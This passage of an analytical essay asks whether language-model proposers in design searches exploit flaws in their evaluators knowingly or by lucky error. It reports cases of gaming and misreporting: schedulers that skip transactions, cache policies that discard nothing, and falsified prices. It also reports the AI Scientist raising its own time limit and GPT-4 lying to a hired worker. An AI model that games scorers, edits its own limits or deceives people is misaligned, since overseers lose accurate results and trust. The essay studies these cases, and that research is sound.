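The one-change search depends on partial credit. Without it, no single change improves the score and the search stalls, unless it happens to start one choice away from the shortcut. Layzell had the same problem with his oscillators, and the amplitude credit he added to get the search started also rewarded circuits for amplifying radio signals.

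### What an exploit says about the searcher

An exploit therefore does not prove that the searcher is an agent, or even that it knows anything about the evaluator. How quickly the exploit appears can be better evidence of knowledge, but only if we know whether partial steps toward it earn credit. If they earn none, the proposer that writes the shortcut one time in a hundred is more than 6,000 times as likely as random sampling to find it within 100 trials, so a quick success would be strong evidence that the proposer had useful information. If every correct choice earns credit, a quick success would be very weak evidence, because a blind search usually succeeds within 100 trials too.

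Knowing about a flaw is also different from choosing a candidate because it uses the flaw. Dharna and colleagues report that many systems trained to play the dungeon game NetHack stayed on the early levels, killing monsters for points instead of trying to finish the game. They write that these systems "did not know" the behavior was undesirable. A language-model proposer may have that information, but the exploit it submits could be identical to one that a blind search found.

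An experimenter could test for a difference by fixing the evaluator's flaw and telling the proposer before the next trial. CMA-ES can't use that information, but a proposer that had chosen the exploit for its effect on the score would have a reason to abandon it immediately.

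## What changes when the proposer understands how it is scored?

A language model can find an exploit by accident, much as a blind search does, because it makes ordinary programming mistakes and some of them happen to raise the score. It might also work out what the evaluator fails to check and write a candidate that exploits that gap. Here, a model *understands* a flaw if it has information about how the flaw affects the score and chooses its candidate for that reason. Both routes can lead to the same program, so the program alone can't show which one the model took.

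### Three transactions out of 300

Database transactions that need the same data can hold each other up, and a good schedule orders them to avoid this. Oved and colleagues had language models evolve scheduling programs for 300 transactions, with a score based on throughput. The best program scored 21,277, about five times as much as the best program from independent sampling. It had scheduled only three of the 300 transactions, and the scorer accepted the result.

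To find such cases, the researchers ran programs again and counted the transactions that each one placed. They went through every run in order and repeated a program only if it would have beaten the best valid one so far, which meant about six repeats per run instead of 200. Once they had removed the exploits, the best score was about 4,400. They checked the other tasks in a similar way:

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
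|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Placing 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast (sending data cheaply) | Sending no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Understating the price | 2 of 113 |
| Prism (serving language models) | Answering 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Nothing of the kind | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn problem | Nothing of the kind | 0 of 120 |

The two mathematical tasks had no exploits because their scorers check the output themselves. In Prism, a separate check on the share of requests answered kept the bad programs out of the results. The false prices in Cloudcast were the hardest to catch. The simulator calculated the price from network data supplied by the program instead of the network in the task, so rerunning the program gave the same false price. Only a comparison of the two networks revealed the problem.

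The transaction exploit looks more like a lucky error than a discovery. Each of the 120 runs had 200 proposals. If every proposal had the same chance p of introducing the exploit, then

1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 3/120

which gives a p of about 1 in 7,900. The 8,000 programs that the model wrote independently, from the task description alone, should then include about one such exploit, with a 36% chance of none. They probably included none, since one would have scored far above the rest and removed evolution's five-fold lead. So the figures are consistent with an error that was equally rare in first attempts and in later ones. A model that had noticed the missing check, and was willing to use it, would presumably have done so in more than three runs.

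Selection made this rare event look common. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. The loop kept showing the model a program that skipped nearly all the work, and the model kept returning edited versions of it, so all the exploiting programs in that run could descend from one mistake.

### Five missing characters

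A language model stores intermediate results for every token of its prompt in a *key-value cache*, which for long prompts can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy saves memory by choosing which tokens' results to discard. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an open model with 35 billion parameters to evolve such policies.

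In two of four runs, the best policy scored 95.6 on a test of long prompts while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache. That was suspiciously close to the 95.7 that a full cache scores, so the researchers checked which tokens the policies kept and found that they had discarded none. The original function put the k most important tokens last and returned only those k. The language model had deleted `[-k:]`, the code that selects them, so the function returned the whole list. With that code restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, while the researchers' best genuine policy scored 84.6.

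The same thing happened in a longer run. By its 1,073rd proposal, the search had found a genuine policy that scored 90.7 at a slightly lower rate of compression. The 1,264th proposal left out the same five characters and scored 95.6, so the search dropped the earlier policy. No genuine policy could have replaced this program, because it discarded nothing, and discarding part of the cache almost always lowers accuracy.

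Forgetting to select part of a list is an easy mistake, and the evaluator gave this one nearly the highest possible score, which is enough to explain all three cases. The longer run gives some reason for doubt, because the deletion was in a function that the starting file marked as outside the editable section. Poudel and colleagues write in one appendix that the default prompt never mentioned this restriction, but in another they describe a prompt that asked for changes to the editable section. If the second description is right, the model went against its instructions, though carelessness could also explain that. The run used a version of the model that doesn't reason before it answers, so there is no written reasoning to check.

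### Idle experts and false labels

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests three evolutionary systems on ten research problems in computer systems. In one problem, a program has to divide work roughly evenly among several processors running a network made of many specialised parts, called experts. The program decides how many copies of each expert to make and where to put them. One candidate balanced the load very well by giving 97% of the experts a weight of zero. The researchers then required at least one copy of every expert.

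They also found that exploits became much more frequent and harder to spot when the model could rewrite whole files instead of only marked sections, though they give no rates. In Cloudcast, a rewritten program left out some of the data and cut the cost by 90%. In Prism, a program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error, and kept running without a limit.

Greater freedom would lead to more exploits even if the model understood nothing, because a larger search space contains more of them. The Prism program looks more deliberate than the others, since it needed two changes that worked together. But Cheng and colleagues observe that GPT-5, one of their two models, tends to write long programs with a lot of code for unusual cases. The code that caught the error could have been there already, for a good reason, when another edit removed the limit.

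Another case is ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles. One language model writes a puzzle that should require certain skills, such as recursion, and a second model reads the code and labels the skills it needs. The aim is to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of ten skills. In a version that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that said simple code required advanced skills. The second model copied these claims into its labels, so the archive seemed to fill up with varied puzzles.

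Dharna and colleagues, who retell the story, describe the first model as lying. However, its prompt had asked for those skills, so a comment naming them was an obvious way to start the program, and the model could have written it without knowing anything about the labeller. ACES solved the problem by showing the labeller only the code, but that doesn't show why the comments appeared.

### Four tests of understanding

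The logs of most design searches contain programs and scores, which are compatible with both explanations. Four further observations would help to separate them:

| Observation | If the model understands the flaw | If selection kept a lucky error |
|---|---|---|
| When the exploit first appears | Often in the first few attempts | At a random point, or after smaller gains |
| Hiding the scoring code | Exploits become rarer | The rate stays the same |
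| Changing the evaluator and telling the model | The next proposal changes | The old exploit continues until scores remove it |
| Asking whether the user wanted this result | The model says no and identifies the flaw | The model may see nothing wrong |

The first attempts are useful evidence of understanding because selection has not yet had any effect. They are not conclusive, since a common slip can also turn up early. A late exploit is weak evidence if the search has made an enormous number of attempts. Alexander Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues about several exploits in that system. Some programs returned complex numbers where the scoring code was written for ordinary ones, and one altered the stored answer that the scorer used for comparison. Novikov also says that the models were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the mathematics, although the second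 exploit sounds like the work of an expert. The models may have known more about Python than about cap sets, but even very unlikely edits can turn up in a search that can run to a million programs.

The most direct test is to hide the evaluator and change nothing else. The comparison between whole files and marked sections doesn't meet this condition, because it also changes what the model can edit. Ishibashi and colleagues gave coding agents access to their whole workspace, including the scoring code, and reported that more capable models produced exploits at higher rates. Understanding the scoring code could explain this result, but so could stronger models simply writing more code that works, since an exploit has to run before it can score. They did not hide the scoring code from the same models to see whether the rates fell.

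*Changing the evaluator* shows whether an exploit depends on one particular flaw. Dharna and colleagues describe Rainbow Teaming, a project that evolved prompts meant to make a language model give unsafe answers. A classifier scored each answer for how likely it was to be unsafe. The search found prompts that confused both the model and the classifier, which then scored safe answers as unsafe, and useless prompts filled the archive. The problem became less severe when the researchers switched to a judge that compared answers with each other. The prompts had evidently depended on the errors of one classifier, as one would expect from selection. But nobody told the proposer about the new judge, so the episode doesn't show how it would have responded if told.

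Poudel and colleagues corrected the faulty policies by hand and scored them again. This measured how good the policies were without their faults, but it didn't test how the proposer would respond if told that the evaluator had been corrected. Oved and colleagues instead changed the proposer, repeating three of their tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. All 118 winning transaction schedules placed every transaction, though three Cloudcast winners again misreported their prices. This is only weak evidence that GPT-5 mini was more likely to produce scheduling exploits, because if the two models had the same chance of doing so, all three scheduling exploits would still come from GPT-5 mini about one time in eight.

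*Asking the model* whether a program is an exploit takes little effort, and some searches already do something close to it. In Ishibashi and colleagues' system, a separate session of a coding agent reads each candidate and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. This screen assumes that a language model can recognise an exploit when asked to look for one, even if the proposer did not recognise it while writing. A fair test would also ask about programs that solve the problem and count how often the model wrongly flags them.

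Written reasoning can provide better evidence because it comes before the action. In a safety test of GPT-4, researchers had the model hire a person online to solve a puzzle that keeps automated programs off websites. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model reasoned privately that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, then claimed to have poor eyesight. The researchers had suggested hiring someone, but the model came up with the false excuse itself. The record of its reasoning connects the excuse with its intended effect, which a score never does. Dharna and colleagues caution that it is an open question whether such reasoning reliably reflects how a model reaches its answer.

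A model can also recognise a test and do nothing improper. In 2024, Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus could find one sentence about pizza toppings in a large collection of unrelated documents. The model found the sentence and added that someone might have inserted it to check whether the model was paying attention. Its answer was correct and honest. Recognising an evaluator is therefore not enough to make a model exploit it, so researchers can't measure exploitation by counting such remarks.

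### Do foundation models "supercharge" the problem?

Dharna and colleagues argue from their collection that *foundation models*, large models trained on broad data, "supercharge" the older failures, because they give a search detailed knowledge of human norms and expectations that it can learn to exploit. People might have hoped that these models would have enough common sense to avoid exploits.

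One of their best cases also comes from NetHack. Researchers trained a reward model on a language model's judgments of what looks like progress, then used its rewards to train a game-playing system. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives between the fourth and ninth levels. The system succeeded in 40% of games, which was unprecedented, but it never left the first level to do so. It killed and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which made the other monsters keep changing their appearance. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the scoring code counted it as the Oracle.

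Earlier methods had not found this exploit, and the researchers suspect that the language model's guidance led to deeper exploration. That supports the claim in one sense, because better guidance helps a search reach rare situations, some of which are exploits. It doesn't show that anything understood the flaw. The language model judged progress, and the system that played the game learned from rewards. Reinforcement learning could have reinforced the trick just as CMA-ES reinforced the movements that made fireballs disappear.

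The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to run experiments and write papers, is stronger evidence of understanding. Its creators limited each experiment to two hours. When one ran out of time, the system edited its code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. This edit is unlikely to be random, because it removed the exact obstacle the system had just met. But many programmers also raise a time limit when a program stops too early. The model clearly connected the limit with the failure, but it may have had no reason to treat the limit as a rule rather than an ordinary setting.

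Another of their stories suggests the opposite. OpenAI trained a model to play Minecraft from recordings of human players, then improved it by reinforcement learning. A glitch in the game can add an item to a player's inventory that the player didn't make. The item is useless, but the reward function counted it, and the model learned to use the glitch. A version trained only on the first few minutes of games did not. The researchers think this version had learned more firmly how to gather materials and make simple tools, because human players reliably do this at the start.

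So knowledge can protect against an exploit, but in Minecraft that protection depended on the rewards. A player needs real tools, not imaginary ones, to go on to collect more valuable things, so playing legitimately earned more reward in the end. In the cache searches, the exploit outscored every legitimate policy. Knowing how to write a good policy would not have prevented the exploit there unless the model also had some reason to reject the higher score.

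The main reply to Dharna and colleagues is that a language model, unlike a random mutation, has some information about what the user wanted, so it could leave the flaw alone or report it. Poudel and colleagues make a similar assumption. They recommend models that reason before answering because they expect such models to be more likely to respect a restriction that the software doesn't enforce, but they didn't test this. Ishibashi and colleagues found that stronger models exploited their scorer more often, which suggests that the assumption is unreliable, although capability is not the same as willingness to follow instructions.

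Both sides could be right about part of the process. The chance that a proposal contains an exploit is

P(exploit) = P(the model finds it) × P(the model submits it, having found it)

A proposer that understands how it is scored is more likely to find an exploit, but may be less likely to submit one it has found. A blind search submits every exploit it finds. In the transaction example, a proposal stumbled on the exploit about once in 7,900 attempts. If a better-informed model noticed the missing check in half its attempts, it would match that rate by submitting the exploit about once in every 3,950 times it noticed, and would do worse if it submitted more often.

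A search makes this harder by giving the model many chances. If the informed model declined 99% of the time, it would submit an exploit in one proposal out of 200. If proposals were independent, the chance of at least one exploit in a run of 200 would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, compared with the blind rate of 2.5% of runs. Selection would then spread the exploit. A model that seems very trustworthy in single conversations could therefore still ruin most design searches.

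The attempts might not be independent. A model that declines for a stable reason, such as a clear instruction that every transaction must appear in the schedule, may decline all 200 times. The average rate over many different tasks doesn't distinguish this model from one that gives in at random. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to give the same model the same flaw many times.

### A comparison that could decide it

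To settle the dispute, someone would have to vary what the model knows while keeping the search the same. The task should have a known flaw that no legitimate candidate needs to exploit. Every condition should use the same model, editable code, selection rule and number of proposals. The model would see the scoring code in only half the runs. Within each half, some prompts would state plainly what the user wants and offer a way to report a flaw without losing the attempt.

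If exploits are lucky errors, showing the model the scoring code should make little difference. If Dharna and colleagues are right in the strong sense, exploits should become more common when the code is visible, even when the prompt makes the user's intention clear. If understanding the scoring leads models to decline to exploit it, visible code should produce more reports of flaws and no increase in exploits. It is also quite possible that visible code would lead to more exploits when the prompt leaves the user's intention unstated and fewer when the prompt makes it clear. In that case, the wording of the task would matter at least as much as the model's knowledge.

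The experiment should also include independent samples, which show what the proposer does before selection has any influence. For the full search, it should count the runs in which an exploit appears, because a count of exploiting programs would include all the copies.

Such a test needs many runs when exploits are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in exploits from 2.5% to 5% of runs, at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 900 runs in each condition. Oved and colleagues' runs averaged almost five million tokens each, so each condition would use more than four billion tokens. For a flaw as common as the one in Prism, which affected 18% of runs, about 90 runs per condition would be enough to detect a doubling.

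*ImpossibleBench* (2025) makes exploits easier to count by using tests that a model can pass only by cheating. Every pass is therefore an exploit, and nobody has to audit the programs. But these tests leave out the honest alternative that a design search nearly always has. A model that cheats when nothing else works might still prefer an honest schedule when it can write a good one, so the comparison needs tasks both with and without an honest solution.

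The flaw should also have occurred naturally, like the missing check on transactions. Claude 3 Opus noticed a planted sentence because it didn't fit the surrounding text, and a planted flaw may look just as artificial. A model that suspects a test might decline to exploit the flaw for that reason alone, and then exploit a similar one in a real search.

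## Can a blind search produce an agent?

Natural selection has no foresight, yet it has produced animals that plan. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use it in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* to illustrate how a search process can differ from what it produces. Plants mostly follow rules that selection tuned in advance, whereas humans can work out behavior that selection never tested, such as building computers. Humans also have aims of their own, and may decide not to have children even though natural selection favors reproduction.

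Natural selection proves that a search without foresight can produce something with foresight. This single case gives little idea of how often that happens, because natural selection had billions of years and a whole planet, while a design search may run for a few days in a space that somebody chose.

### Four premises

A blind search will tend to return an agent, given enough trials, if four things are true:

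- The search space contains agents.
- Agents do better at the task than other candidates.
- The search can reach them, by a lucky step or a chain of improvements.
- The evaluator doesn't screen them out in some other way, such as by charging for computing time.

These conditions are much like those for a blind exploit, and none of them requires the proposer to have information about what an agent is. An agent here is still a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects.

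Hubinger and colleagues use a narrower concept. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A *mesa-optimizer* is an optimizer that another optimizer found while searching for a way to do some task. Its objective may differ from the one used to select it. Suppose a system is trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to look for doors or for red things and get the same training score, and the difference would appear only in a maze with blue doors.

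This definition depends on what happens inside a system, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Demski objects in *Selection vs Control* that the definition also leaves out plants and guided missiles, which steer towards outcomes without comparing alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent, unsafe objectives that worry them. A system without internal search could still be an agent in the sense used here.

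### When does internal search pay?

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when a task favours internal search. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities. The outer search has P bits to spend on a task with N different situations, each of which needs its own behavior. It can spend them all on tuning rules in advance, or spend f(x) of them on building a system that does x bits of searching for itself in each situation. The total optimization for each situation is then

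(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and a system that does 10 bits of searching takes 200 bits to build. With 10 situations, tuned rules get 100 bits per situation, and the searching system gets 80 + 10 = 90. With 100 situations, tuned rules get 10 bits per situation, and the searching system gets 8 + 10 = 18. Internal search does better whenever N is greater than f(x)/x, which is 200/10 = 20 here.

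They call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. For instance, it assumes that building a searcher takes the same effort whatever the task, which probably isn't true. They also expect a penalty on running time to favour rules worked out in advance, and pressure for short programs to favour internal search. A general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze.

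### Three search spaces

The premises fare very differently in three kinds of search space:

| Premise | 14 training settings | Small programs | Scaffolds for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The space contains agents | No | Simple ones, arguably | Yes, if the designer includes them |
| Agents do better at the task | Irrelevant | Only if outputs affect what happens next | On some tasks |
| The search can reach them | Irrelevant | Through a series of improvements | In a single mutation |
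| The evaluator lets them through | Irrelevant | Usually | Often not, if it charges for cost |

The 14 settings in Karpathy's script fail at the first premise, because a list of numbers does not select actions. However, each list controls the training of a neural network, and gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights step by step, is also a search. If a training run produced an agent, gradient descent would have found it under conditions that the outer search chose. A run is very unlikely to produce one, because it trains a small text predictor for only five minutes.

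**Small programs** are a less clear case. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved whole machine-learning algorithms from 65 mathematical operations, most of them at high-school level. Each candidate program has one part that sets up its memory, one that makes predictions, and one that can change the memory after seeing the correct answer. The search copies a good program and makes a random change, such as inserting an instruction or replacing a number. It has no information about learning or neural networks.

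Good programs are rare in this space. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in ten million matched a standard method, and evolution was about five times as efficient as random search. On harder problems, random search found nothing. Real and colleagues then generated data from a small neural network and used evolution to search for a program that could predict the data. To make this feasible, they allowed only the operations that such a network needs and fixed the program's length.

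With data from a single network, evolution produced a program with the network's formula and weights written directly into it. With data from as many as 100 networks, no single set of weights would work, and evolution produced code that learned the weights by gradient descent. This fits the toy model well, since storing the answer was enough for one situation, but storing a method for finding it worked better for many.

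In a more open experiment, the search started from empty programs and could use many more operations. Its best program scored 84.1% at telling apart pairs of image categories, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network. Evolution built this program through a series of smaller improvements, which random search can't accumulate.

So a blind search can produce something that learns. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers, but they would not call this one a mesa-optimizer, because the task was to find a good learner. The algorithm isn't an agent either. It receives the correct answer after each prediction, whatever it predicted, so its outputs have no effects it could take into account. Planning programs are also hard to write in this search space because it has no loops. A program that compared 50 plans would probably need separate instructions for each.

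In *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch*, Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a task in which outputs do have effects. They evolved programs to control a simulated four-legged robot. At a random moment, all the motors in one leg failed. No sensor detected the failure directly, so a program could detect it only from how the robot moved. The evolved programs kept information in memory from one step to the next, and the best kept the robot walking under conditions where two types of trained neural network failed.

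A robot that stands still rarely falls, so the researchers screened out programs that did this instead of walking. They set both of a program's scores to zero if it stayed up for more than 400 steps but earned less than 50 points for walking.

This controller comes closer to being an agent, since it acts differently when its actions start to have different effects. But it doesn't search through possible plans, so it isn't a mesa-optimizer. Its ancestors also faced many broken legs, so it may just be carrying out a response that evolution tuned. A harder test would swap the motor signals of two legs, a change that none of its ancestors had faced.

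**Scaffolds** make it much easier to find an agent. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026), Kumar, Lei and colleagues describe a search space in which each part of a system can be ordinary code, a single call to a language model, or an *agent loop*, in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. An evolutionary algorithm chooses among these options and among several language models. One mutation can turn a fixed procedure into an agent loop. The language model already supplies whatever ability to plan the system has, so the search doesn't have to build a planner.

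The algorithm scores each system on correctness and cost, and keeps any system that no other beats on both. The researchers also built systems by hand for comparison. The table gives correctness and cost per 100 questions for six of their tasks. The last column shows the result of applying the algorithm's rule to those figures.

| Task | Fixed workflow | Agent loop | Single call | Does the agent loop survive? |
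|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding dates | 0.84, $0.28 | 0.93, $0.99 | 0.52, $0.10 | Yes |
| Geometric shapes | 0.30, $0.63 | 0.35, $2.40 | 0.53, $0.07 | No |
| Penguins in a table | 0.63, $0.21 | 0.72, $0.54 | 0.93, $0.05 | No |
| Understanding sports | 0.87, $0.13 | 0.88, $0.29 | 0.65, $0.02 | Yes |
| Financial questions | 0.75, $0.12 | 0.32, $0.95 | 0.62, $0.14 | No |
| Medical records | 0.87, $0.64 | 0.69, $0.65 | 0.00, $0.22 | No |

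The agent loop costs more than the other two on every task, so an evaluator that counts cost would keep it only where it is the most accurate. On these figures, the evaluator would remove the agents on four of the six tasks, even without a rule against agents. The results come from one language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and a stronger one might do better in a loop.

A search with a noisy evaluator can also select an elaborate scaffold when a simpler procedure would work better. Gideoni and colleagues tested scaffolds for competition mathematics and found that those selected on noisy scores did worse on new questions than a simple majority vote.

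### Learners that change their own future

A blind outer loop can also produce behavior that looks like planning in a system that can't plan. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners whose outputs change their later inputs. For example, a news recommender could raise its accuracy by predicting its readers better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. Its designers usually want only the first.

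Krueger and colleagues trained the learners with an outer loop called *population-based training*. Many learners train in parallel. After every T steps, the outer loop scores them, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The outer loop contains no model of the learners or their environment.

In their main test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. In each round it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on the one it made in the previous round:

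| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the learners to maximize only the current reward, so they should learn to defect. Each learner was a single adjustable number that determined its probability of defecting, so it could not represent the next round.

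The learners defected without the outer loop, but with it they often learned to cooperate, especially when populations were large and the intervals between copying were short. The most obvious explanation is that cooperators end up with higher rewards over several rounds, so the outer loop copies them.

But this also happened when T was 1, so that the outer loop saw only the latest reward. Krueger and colleagues explain it with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The table follows their example and continues it by the same rule, with no other changes in behavior:

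| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, ½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies learner 1 onto learner 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, ½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies learner 2 onto learner 1 (no change) |
| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto learner 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto learner 1 (no change) |
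| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator onto learner 2 |

Two rounds later, all five cooperate and score 0. Defection raises the defector's score once and then lowers it. The outer loop never calculates this, but a learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated before, so its current reward reflects its past behavior.

Two control experiments support the two explanations. When the researchers used a different outer loop, which adds up rewards over T rounds, cooperation appeared only if T was greater than 1. They also tested Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. It learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point, so an outer loop isn't always necessary for the effect.

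Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers became more interested in whatever the service showed them, and they used it more or less often depending on how much they liked the articles. The outer loop selected recommenders for accuracy. Across 20 trials, it made them accurate sooner, but it also made the mix of readers and their interests change faster. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the loop increased these changes when accuracy was above 60% and reduced them when it was below. The researchers had built the changes into the simulation, so it can't show how often real services cause them, but it does show that adding an outer loop can increase them even when the performance measure stays the same.

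One remedy is to rotate the learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's cooperation benefits the next learner to arrive. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma almost to the level seen without an outer loop, but it made little difference in the news simulation.

Cooperation alone doesn't make these learners agents. One adjustable number can't represent the future, and the finished policy would keep cooperating even if cooperation stopped being beneficial. But the designers thought they had built learners with no reason to influence their own future inputs, and the outer loop removed that safety property. Checking only how each learner trains would miss the loss.

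### A search that starts with an agent

Some newer systems search over agents directly. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that varies the code of a coding agent. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so Zhang and colleagues test each change on programming problems instead.

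The search begins with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own attempts and propose an improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to its own code.
4. Test the new agent, and add it to the archive if it works and can still edit code.

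The search varies the tools, prompts and procedures around the agent's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not the model itself. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. The improvements included a more precise editing tool and a procedure for trying a problem several times and picking the best attempt.

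On Polyglot, a second set of programming problems, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 problems the search used, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The original agent scored about the same on both, so luck or overfitting probably explains part of the larger gain on the 50 problems. But much of the improvement was general. When the researchers switched the SWE-bench agents to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original design solved 19.0% of the problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

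The archive helped the search reach better agents. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, and a search that kept only the best agent would have discarded them. A version with no archive did worse, as did one in which the original agent wrote all the changes.

This is a mixed case because the rule for choosing parents uses only scores and numbers of offspring, but the proposer is a language model that reads logs and writes code. The search also doesn't show how an agent could arise from something that isn't one, since it starts with an agent in the software developer's sense and discards any offspring that can't edit code. Kumar and colleagues' evaluator, by contrast, can remove agents because of their cost.

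Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the rule for choosing parents outside the agents' control. Later systems vary the design. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive a whole line of descendants is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system whose modification procedure can itself be modified.

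### A knowledgeable proposer in a narrow space

A proposer with a great deal of knowledge can also produce something that cannot act on anything. A language model used to pack 26 circles may have information about the literature, the current record and how the scoring works, but its solution is a list of 78 numbers, three for each circle. Even if the proposer were an agent, the packing would not show it.

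Gideoni and colleagues explain that some of the programs that produce circle packings do so by searching through possible arrangements and returning the best one they find. Such a program is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it compares options using an objective written into its code. But its options are arrangements of circles, and it doesn't select any of them for its effects on the world, so internal search isn't enough to make a program an agent.

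The designer of the search space decides whether it contains any agents. The task and the evaluator determine whether agents do better than simpler candidates and whether they pass other tests. The proposer's knowledge mostly affects how quickly the search finds them. Real and colleagues found that good algorithms for even a trivial task can be as rare as one in 10¹². At the researchers' top speed of 10,000 programs per second, one processor core would need about three years to find one at random. A language model could probably write a suitable algorithm on its first attempt.

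Knowledge could also help a search avoid producing agents. A language model might recognise an agent loop and leave it out if the prompt asked for a fixed procedure. A blind search can't follow such a request, so the designer would have to remove agent loops from the search space or have the evaluator reject them.

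## Does an agent need a model of the world?

The evolved programs that kept a simulated robot walking on a broken leg may have relied on a tuned reflex, which doesn't have to predict anything. So a system with little or no model of the world can behave somewhat like an agent. Researchers have proved mathematical results that partly answer whether this remains possible as tasks get more varied.

### Selection and control

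In *Selection vs Control*, Demski divides optimization into two clusters. *Selection* tries many options, gets feedback on each and keeps the best. Only the final output matters, so a bad option wastes only the effort of trying it. *Control* follows a single path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly several courses and keep the best one. It gets partial feedback on the way, and each adjustment affects which adjustments are still possible.

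Demski's examples show that control, modelling and search can occur separately:

| System | How it works | Model of the world | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Corrects the temperature when its sensor shows an error | None | No |
| Guided missile | Tracks its target and steers towards it | A simple one, of where the target is | Probably not, if it steers by a formula |
| Chess program | Examines many moves, then plays one | The rules of the game | Yes |

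The chess program is a controller, because every move in a real game counts, but it chooses its moves by selection. Demski says this is the best known way to build a powerful controller. He also thinks systems become "agent-like" somewhere before that stage, though he doesn't say exactly where.

The nesting also goes the other way. A clever search is itself a controller, because each evaluation uses up resources that the search can't get back. In the running example, a proposer that wastes 50 of its 288 daily trials has only 238 left. Demski considers how search changes as each evaluation takes more resources. If evaluations take almost none, a program can check every option. As they take more, it can test fewer, until it must name one candidate without testing any, which is pure control.

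Demski isn't sure whether the distinction sorts systems into two kinds or describes two ways of analysing the same system, from inside and from outside. Natural selection is one of the cases he finds hard to classify. It clearly selects, but its trials are also living organisms whose lives affect what comes next.

### Searching a pile of rocks

A later refinement of Demski's distinction classifies searches by where the options are. Suppose someone has 1,000 rocks and a reference weight, and wants the heaviest rock that doesn't outweigh it. With a balance scale, they can compare each rock with the reference and, if it isn't too heavy, with the best rock so far. This is *search in the territory*, and it takes up to 2,000 weighings. They can also weigh every rock once, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same algorithm on the numbers, which is *search in a map*.

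The map has the advantage when there are many tasks. Someone can make it before the reference weight arrives, or even before anyone has decided what the task is. Ten tasks with ten different reference weights would take up to 20,000 weighings on the balance, but only 1,010 with the spreadsheet. A map also adds sources of error, since the scale may drift, someone may mistype a number, or the labels may fall off the rocks. And because the spreadsheet records only weight, it doesn't help with a task such as finding the prettiest rock.

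One objection is that no sharp line separates the two kinds of search. Someone could lay out the rocks in order of weight and then use the row as they would a spreadsheet. A missile may navigate by satellite until it is near its target and then switch to its own sensors. A map is also a physical object, so a search in a map still takes place in the world.

The objection seems right, but we can still distinguish map from territory relative to a particular purpose. A five-minute training run in Karpathy's autoresearch is a search in the territory if the aim is a low score after five minutes, but it is a small and possibly misleading map if the aim is to learn how to train a much larger model.

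### What a robust decision-maker must know

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" covers everything from learned simulators to video generators. The theorems need a more exact meaning, and the two main results each define the term differently.

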